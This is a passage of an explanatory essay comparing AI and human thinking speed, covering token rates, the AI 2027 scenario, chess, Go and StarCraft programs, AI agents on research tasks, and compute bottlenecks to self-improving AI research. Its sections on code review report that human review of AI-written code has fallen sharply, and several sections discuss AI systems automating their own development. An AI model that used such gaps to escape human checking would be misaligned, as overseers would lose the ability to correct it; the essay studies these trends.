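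A month later, a newer version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* reported minutes per task instead. The top-scoring model scored 65 and took 41.5 minutes per task, while the next in the table scored 62 and took 14.1. Long times don't guarantee good answers, since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash took 51.4 minutes and scored 27.

The fastest models are much less capable than the best ones. Celeris-1 writes 1,663 tokens a second, 200 times human speed by Steinhardt's standard, but has no score on the index. K2 Horizon writes 681 tokens a second and scores 18, compared with 59 for the leader in October.

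Specialised chips could narrow this gap. A model has to load its parameters (its adjustable numbers) from memory for every token, unless it drafts several at once. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a model that fills the chip is limited to about 42 tokens a second. Cerebras's chip, which is the size of an entire silicon wafer, reads its memory about 5,800 times as fast, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress. But each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes and costs two to three million dollars. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need 114 wafers costing at least $228 million, compared with 56 H100s costing about $2.2 million.

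A hardware engineer who commented on Erdil's post proposed building a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the model. He thought this could run a million times faster than the brain, but a model of GPT-3's size would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 uses for its multiplying circuits. Erdil doubted that signals could cross so much silicon fast enough. The engineer conceded that owners would earn more from slower chips that many users share.

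The number of copies is harder to check because few companies publish how many they run, but total output gives some idea. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated 100 billion words a day, which is what 183,000 people would produce at 380 words a minute around the clock. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI averaged about a trillion tokens of output a day over that year, equivalent to 1.4 million such people. If so, one company passed Steinhardt's million copies six years early. But these copies were answering separate requests rather than doing research together on one project, and total output doesn't show whether they learned from one another.

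### What a token is worth

Steinhardt doubted that a model's token represents as much thought as a person's. Models were wordy, so each word conveyed less thought than a human's, but they also wrote code and referenced arguments that would take a person much longer to produce. Models also differ in how many tokens they use to get similar results. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its tests of programming agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent.

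Erdil objected that better models often produce tokens more slowly. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, yet he considered it the faster thinker because it got further with any difficult task. He likened judging thinking speed by token speed to calling a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. He preferred to compare total computation, and noted that the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. In his view, those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

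Several commenters replied that speed should be compared by timing people and models on tasks both can do. One estimated that models were 10 to 100 times faster on such tasks. Another calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, over 100 times a programmer's usual output, but admitted that models at the time wrote mostly routine code. Timing shared tasks is the better method, and it doesn't require counting tokens. But it can't give a speed ratio for tasks that only people can do, and those tasks matter most for claims about surpassing top experts.

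Token counts may also become a worse measure of thinking speed as models change. If a chain of reasoning needs more steps than the model has layers, the model has to write a token and read it back in. That token carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal representation it came from consists of thousands of numbers. AI 2027 describes hypothetical models that feed this representation back directly, which could pass on over 1,000 times as much information at each step. Such a model could do far more thinking between one written token and the next.

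### The speeds assumed in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that this takes 6% of the company's computing power and that each programmer uses about eight copies. At eight copies each, 200,000 copies would make only 25,000 programmers, so one of the numbers must be off by a factor of two.

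The compute supplement has somewhat different figures:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second | Multiple of 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 28 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 35 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 43 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 52 |

The last column uses Steinhardt's standard; the supplement's own summary gives a speed of about 20 times human thinking speed on average. The speed for early 2027 is more than twice that of the leading public models in late 2026, although a company might run its internal copies faster than the ones it sells.

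The supplement also calculates how much total output falls when fewer copies run faster, and finds a larger loss than Steinhardt did. A thousand of the chips it forecasts for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth. By Steinhardt's formula, the same gain in speed would cut it only to between a fifth and a sixth. The loss may be even larger than the supplement calculates, because it assumes that connections between chips cause no delay in the fast arrangement.

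In the scenario, the 50,000 sped-up programmers make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only four times faster, because more programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit the pace. One of these is research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. It is hard for Agent-3 to learn because feedback is slow and data are scarce. Under the formula for bottlenecks, doing 78% of a project's work 30 times faster makes the whole project four times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the factor of four an uncertain best guess. They expect overall AI progress to be only roughly twice as fast, because they attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

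## Chess, Go and StarCraft: speed against the best players

A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat a leading Go professional in 2016, so machines have already overtaken top experts in both games. The contests are no longer close. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Stockfish, a free chess program, explains that rating it on the human scale has become virtually impossible, because people can't get enough draws against it. Chess programmers have spent decades measuring how much of this superiority comes from speed.

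### Deep Blue against Kasparov

A traditional chess program tries its possible moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula based on the number of pieces and factors such as the king's safety. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option at every turn.

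A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every move would take about 35 times as long to look one turn further ahead. The standard method, alpha-beta search, avoids most of this work. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. Each extra turn then multiplies the search time by only about six.

Chess suits this kind of search because its rules determine exactly which position follows each move and what the result is when the game ends. A program can try a line of moves without waiting for anything outside the machine, so in terms of Amdahl's law, nearly all of the work can be sped up.

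Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. A 1997 magazine article, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, puts an earlier version at 100 million a second and 33 million times Kasparov's speed, which implies that he evaluated about three a second. Kasparov beat that version in 1996. By the second match, the ratio was about 67 million to one, or 26 doublings, and he was still competitive. He evidently chose his three positions a second very well, though he must also have recognised a great deal at a glance that a count of positions leaves out.

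The machine's designers had worked out in advance how fast it needed to be. They used Elo ratings, in which the difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger one's expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, estimated how fast a machine would have to search to match Kasparov. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined 700,000 positions a second and lost to him in 1989. Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger, and they added another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Experience with other programs suggested that each extra turn of lookahead was worth about 200 points, so they needed about three more turns. Each turn multiplied the number of positions by about six, so the machine would have to examine 700,000 × 6³,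 or roughly 150 million, positions a second.

The forecast fits the results well, with a loss at 100 million positions per second and a win at 200 million. But for the second match IBM had also made it possible to adjust the evaluation function between games. That function took up two thirds of the area of each chess chip and covered trapped pieces, pawn structure and many other concepts developed by human players. Deep Blue therefore beat the best human player by applying human chess knowledge at very high speed.

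The same approach failed in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the game as too subtle for scientists to find rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from games how to evaluate positions. AlphaGo, which won in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself.

### How AlphaZero won with fewer positions

The AI company DeepMind then applied the same method to chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a 100-game match between their program AlphaZero and Stockfish, played at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, or 875 times as many.

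AlphaZero replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The search favors moves that have a high probability or a high expected result and that it hasn't yet explored much. It then averages the expected results of the positions it reaches.

The averaging also reduces the effect of evaluation errors. An alpha-beta search follows the line with the best score, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel errors in opposite directions. Silver and colleagues suggest that this helped AlphaZero combine an error-prone network with a deep search. In their tests, AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

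The match was not entirely fair, because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing the results of its analysis. At 70 million positions a second, it examined 4.2 billion in a minute, which left about a quarter of a byte for each. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, records that a later version lost between 48 and 95 rating points when its memory was about 90% to 95% full. AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points, so the shortage of memory could account for much of it. But even a draw would have been striking, given how few positions AlphaZero examined.

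Counting positions also understates how much computing AlphaZero did. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and its large network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's formula. The match shows that a fast computer can play better by evaluating a few well-chosen positions carefully than by evaluating many quickly.

In shogi, or Japanese chess, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo, which examined nearly 900 times as many positions.

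Stockfish's developers have since adopted neural networks. Computer Chess Index (2026) shows the program's rating in short games rising from 3,158 to 3,326 with version 12, which introduced a neural evaluation in 2020. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the makers of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, supplied billions of positions to train a later version. Stockfish 16, released in 2023, removed the handwritten evaluation.

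Speed still matters for Stockfish, which uses a small network it can update quickly after each move. In one test, turning off these quick updates cut its speed by 46% and lowered its rating by 68 points.

### Where the throughput went

AlphaZero's speed mattered most during training. In nine hours, it played 44 million games of chess against itself, or about 1,400 a second, using 5,000 specialised chips. A professional who played ten games every day would play about 180,000 in 50 years and would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

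AlphaZero began by playing at random, knowing only the rules. For each move in training, it ran 800 simulated continuations, which usually found better moves than the network suggested by itself. The network then learned to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large, training minimised

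(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the network's predicted result, z is the actual one, p is the probability it gave to each move and π is the search's preference for that move. A better network guided the next search to better moves, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After four hours, or around 19 million games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish.

Bostrom's claim that speed can eventually produce quality holds for AlphaZero, which developed its judgement by playing a very large number of games against itself and could then search fewer positions. It also rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. Silver and colleagues found that it had discovered and frequently played all 12 of the most common human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in a database of human games.

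The method needs far more games than a person does to learn to play well, but that hardly matters when another million games take about 12 minutes.

AlphaZero learned Go in the same way, from 21 million games in 34 hours, and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It did not play the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for much longer.

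### What each doubling of speed adds

To measure the effect of speed alone, programmers have a program play against a copy of itself that gets more time. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so any difference in results comes from the amount of search.

| Program | Rating points gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| Chess 4.5, 1976 | over 60, averaged over a tenfold speed-up |
| Belle, early 1980s | 77 to 100 |
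| Komodo, 2016 | 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59, 51 |
| Stockfish, games of about a minute | 73, averaged over three doublings |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5, from 1 to 16 seconds | 55, 47, 44, 34 |
| Stockfish 14, from 1 to 16 seconds | 37, 35, 15, 27 |

The figures for Chess 4.5 and Belle come from Hsu and colleagues. They put Belle's gain at close to 100 points per doubling, but 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed works out at 77 per doubling. The Komodo results, from the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, show the decline most clearly, with 490 points added by the first four doublings and 276 by the next four. The last two rows come from *Time odds matches*. Stockfish's uneven gains there are probably noise, because the test used only one or two thousand games at each speed, and Stockfish's official FAQ recommends tens of thousands for measuring small differences.

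Part of the decline comes from how ratings treat draws. Strong programs draw more often, which pushes their scores towards 50% and makes their ratings look closer together. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one contributor reports that the gain per doubling falls much less if draws are left out of the calculation. Another contributor, Kai Laskos, had suggested that doubling the time would eventually stop adding anything, at a rating of around 3,700 or 3,800. In 2020, he withdrew such general claims because the answer depends on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws. He noted that a perfect player could even have a lower rating than an imperfect one that is better at setting traps for weak opponents.

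An earlier prediction of a limit also failed. When Belle played against itself, the gains fell off sharply beyond eight turns of lookahead, but later, faster machines did better than predicted from this result. Hsu and colleagues suggested that this was because they were designed for deeper searches, with different chess knowledge and a more selective choice of lines. The Belle result showed diminishing returns for one program with a fixed level of judgement, which doesn't set a limit for its successors.

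According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well in games of about ten seconds, and about 16 times as long in games of about a minute. Stockfish 17 chooses and evaluates positions better, and it is harder for the older version to make up for this by searching faster when both have more time. AlphaZero's result came against a version of Stockfish that searched 875 times as fast. That lead is nearly ten doublings, which would be worth hundreds of rating points between programs of equal judgement.

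Chess search also divides well among processors because different threads can explore different lines at once, whereas in some other work every step depends on the last. In an older Stockfish test, eight processing threads added 179 points and eight times as much time added 218, so the eight threads helped about as much as a five- or sixfold increase in time. In *Stockfish 8*, two threads with half the time played almost as well as one thread with the full time. A chess programmer can therefore get most of the benefit of serial speed by adding processors.

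### AlphaStar's actions and decisions

Speed matters in StarCraft II in a way it doesn't in chess, because players run an economy and command up to hundreds of units at once in real time instead of taking turns. A program could win by making better decisions or just by giving orders faster than a human physically can.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in matches played in December 2018 and shown publicly in January 2019. AlphaStar could see more of the map at once than a person can through the game's camera, and it played only one of the game's three races, on one map. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A version that had to use the camera then lost a game to Komincz.

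Many viewers complained about AlphaStar's bursts of very fast, precise actions during battles, which a modest average rate can hide. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* largely accepts that the contest was uneven but warns that counting actions can't settle how much this mattered, because an action in combat is worth more than a redundant click and people have to aim a mouse and move the camera. A former semi-professional, commenting on the article at LessWrong, thought the whole debate misguided because working out the right actions very quickly is what makes someone good at StarCraft. Deciding quickly is part of that skill, but a program can also carry out the same decision faster and more accurately than a person.

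DeepMind (2019) then tested a version of AlphaStar under stricter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes them. AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and it had to move a camera to see parts of the map fully. It responded to what it saw about 110 milliseconds later. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

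AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, while people averaged 234 to 317. It was also slower in the busiest 0.1% of play, when it exceeded 537 to 823 actions a minute and people exceeded 789 to 1,663. These figures use the game's own count of actions, which differs from the count used for the limit. Wünsch judged AlphaStar's control excellent but no longer superhuman, though he also co-wrote the study.

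Under these limits, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players on the European server. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while Wünsch's was about 6,336. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* notes that it couldn't beat the very best players. In Scientific American, the AI researcher Dave Churchill said it was not close to world-champion level and was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The test was a poor way to find such weaknesses, because AlphaStar played anonymously and its opponents had little chance to study it. The study doesn't show that AlphaStar made better decisions than the best professionals when playing at human speed.

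Vinyals and colleagues also trained AlphaStar with different limits on how fast it could act, in a simplified version of the experiment. Lowering the limit made it much weaker, but raising it also made it weaker, perhaps because it spent its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies.

### What made practice pay

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator because the rules of chess determine exactly what follows from any move. It could practise as much as its makers' resources allowed, and each game ended in an unambiguous win, draw or loss. Stockfish's developers rely on the same conditions when they improve their program by hand. According to the Stockfish 16 announcement, they can test new ideas by playing games on tens of thousands of processors.

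StarCraft has these features too, but AlphaStar still needed to learn from human games. A player who has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first after switching to aircraft, and random experimentation is very unlikely to find the thousands of actions needed to use aircraft well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of players.

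AlphaStar then trained for 44 days against a growing league of opponents, some of them trained to find its weaknesses. Each program in training ran 16,000 games at once and learned from about 25,000 new decisions a second. At 370 milliseconds per decision, that amounts to roughly 1,100 years of play over the 44 days. The training raised AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%.

Scientific and creative work may lack any of these features. A chemist can't calculate exactly how every new compound will behave, and has to run many trials in a laboratory. At one trial a day, it would take 120,000 years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played. A novelist can produce many drafts, but no rule determines which is best, and readers may disagree for decades. Some tasks, such as writing a program to pass a set of tests, are much closer to a game.

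Machines can also acquire judgement from people, as Deep Blue did from its designers and AlphaStar from recorded games. Language models acquire much of theirs from human writing. AlphaStar became a good StarCraft player by imitating people, but it needed practice games, each with a clear result, to get near the top.

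## AI agents and machine-learning researchers on the same tasks

In some machine-learning research, a computer can score each attempt, which is also the feature of chess that mattered most for AlphaZero. An engineer who wants a training program to run faster, for example, can change the code and time it. Other parts of the research, such as choosing a question that deserves a year's effort, have no score. AI agents, which are language models that run software and act on the results over many steps, now beat skilled people at many scored tasks but still do badly at research that has no score.

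### RE-Bench and longer time limits

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts. In one problem, the participant has to speed up a program that trains a language model without changing what the program does. In another, the participant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. A program scores every solution, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes RE-Bench with the automatically verifiable tests.

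The 61 human experts worked for eight hours at a time. When the experts and the agents each had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

Fast trial and error explains much of this pattern. A person spends a good part of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and getting a first version to run. An agent reads the code in seconds and can test many versions in the same two hours and keep the one that scores best.

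But an agent that keeps starting afresh soon gains less from each new attempt. If its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 4 attempts averages about 60 points, the best of 16 about 68, and the best of 100 about 75. A person's later hours, by contrast, build on the earlier ones. Someone who discovers in the third hour that the program spends most of its time waiting for memory can spend the next five hours reducing those delays.

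The agents of 2024 are long out of date, and people given more time no longer overtake agents as reliably. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise recent test reports from AI companies. In these reports, models generally do better than people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

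### Fixed goals in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new version of its Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

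Mythos Preview's code ran about 13 times as fast as the researcher's. Anthropic reports how many hours the researcher worked but not how long the model took, so the test doesn't show whether the model also worked faster. The company also warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

Agents have found much less to improve in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in the least time. According to The Decoder, METR counted 82 successive improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up amounts to about 350 such gains, or 5,600 hours.

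METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $10,000 would pay for about four 1% gains by people, though METR calls its estimate of human effort very uncertain. Agents can make progress in this contest with enough searching. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Prime Intellect in which a large automated search over training settings beat the human baseline.

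*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. The code in Anthropic's test presumably still had many easy improvements left, whereas people had already spent thousands of hours making the easy improvements to the speedrun. The 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test is therefore a poor guide to how much the same model would improve a program that experts have worked on for years.

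Anthropic has also given agents a problem that is closer to research, namely how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap between them, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. A group of agents that shared their findings recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, with about $18,000 of computing.

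If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they recovered about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, and the agents recovered about 0.12. This comparison favors the researchers because the agents closed more of the gap, and the last part is usually the hardest to close. Still, much of the agents' lead may come from working about ten times as many hours. The agents designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

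### Research without a fixed score

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

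Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that may get stuck at any moment needs someone available to help, which limits how many agents one researcher can run well. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement in isolation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which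 the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. The models' advice may therefore also lead researchers to abandon good decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that had not yet been published so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect changes in the character of the tabular data a model receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They gave one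 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose.

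The research failed because the agents gave up on good ideas too early. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never changed course in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and the reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents did not seem to account for how much they could do in the time they had.

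More rounds of revision did not help either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the AI reviews listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One human expert saw the hypotheses become less interesting as the agent discarded each one. Because both papers were bad, it is also unclear whether the AI reviewers could recognize a good one.

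Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, over months and with far more computing power. Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. The team repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it. That agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses. More capable models have come out since.

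AI-written papers have sometimes passed ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

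### Where the extra code goes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are packages of proposed changes that have been accepted into the shared code. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 of them, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month.

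Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with others whose use had not changed in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one weakly significant and the other not significant. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in newer code, but by only 12% in code from before 2022, a gain that could have been due to chance.

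Code review did not keep up with code writing. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Software reviewed 84% by the end, up from 19%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests no sudden fall in quality, but this measure excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

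Human review of AI research code also shows some decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from who uses AI rather than from how people treat AI-written code. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% before AI agents existed.

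In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they still check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

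The gain is even smaller when measured by software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by 30%. The formula for bottlenecks would give this result if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Some of the extra activity may also have been worth less than what developers did before.

### Computing power as a limit

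A company can relieve its reviewers by automating more of their work, at some risk, but getting more chips is harder. Machine-learning researchers need those chips because they usually have to train models to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this need for computing power among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve its own software faster and faster without additional hardware.

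The force of the objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that a company spends a third of its research budget on researchers and the rest on chips, and that AI then supplies ten times as much research labour while the number of chips stays the same. (Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.) Standard economic formulas give very different results:

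| How labour and chips combine | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 4 times |
| Each can partly replace the other | 2.2 times |
| Each is a poor replacement for the other | 1.4 times |
| The work needs both in fixed proportions | none |

The figure in the second row is ten raised to the power of one third, which is labour's share of the budget. The figure in the third row comes from the formula for bottlenecks, with one third of the work done ten times faster. Under that formula, even unlimited labour would give an overall speedup of only 1.5 times.

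In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which kind of case applies by looking at how the use of labour and computing had varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that its researchers want to run more experiments than its computing capacity allows. Security restrictions cut the computing that went to its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but its computing supply had grown considerably too, so the record doesn't show how much agents contributed.

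Better algorithms could loosen the limit by letting the same chips train more models. Agents might also choose more informative experiments. But some ideas work only at large scale, so experiments may have to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether they have to.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional staff or chips. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their data suggest that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, while research effort has roughly tripled each year. A threefold algorithmic gain raises the index by about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort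 again, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

One estimate, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, puts the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, and each round of improvement would be weaker than the one before. The 9% is a rough estimate and seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

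Even if the figure passes 15%, the acceleration may be a temporary "growth spurt", as Cunningham and colleagues call it. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. If a training process has two parts and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have a limit; for example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

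Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already very good at. It argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. This works if people can tell early which projects to stop. But in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents kept working on a poor idea for days, and the experts judged the work only at the end.

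In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They suggest it would help if a company experimented by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. An even cheaper option would be for the company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

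## Mathematics: mass production of proofs and the work of checking them

Pure mathematics should suit fast machines better than any other science does. Machine-learning researchers wait for training runs and chemists wait for reactions, but a mathematician mostly needs time to think and write, so faster thinking can speed up nearly the whole project. A computer can also check a finished proof if it is written in a form the computer can read.

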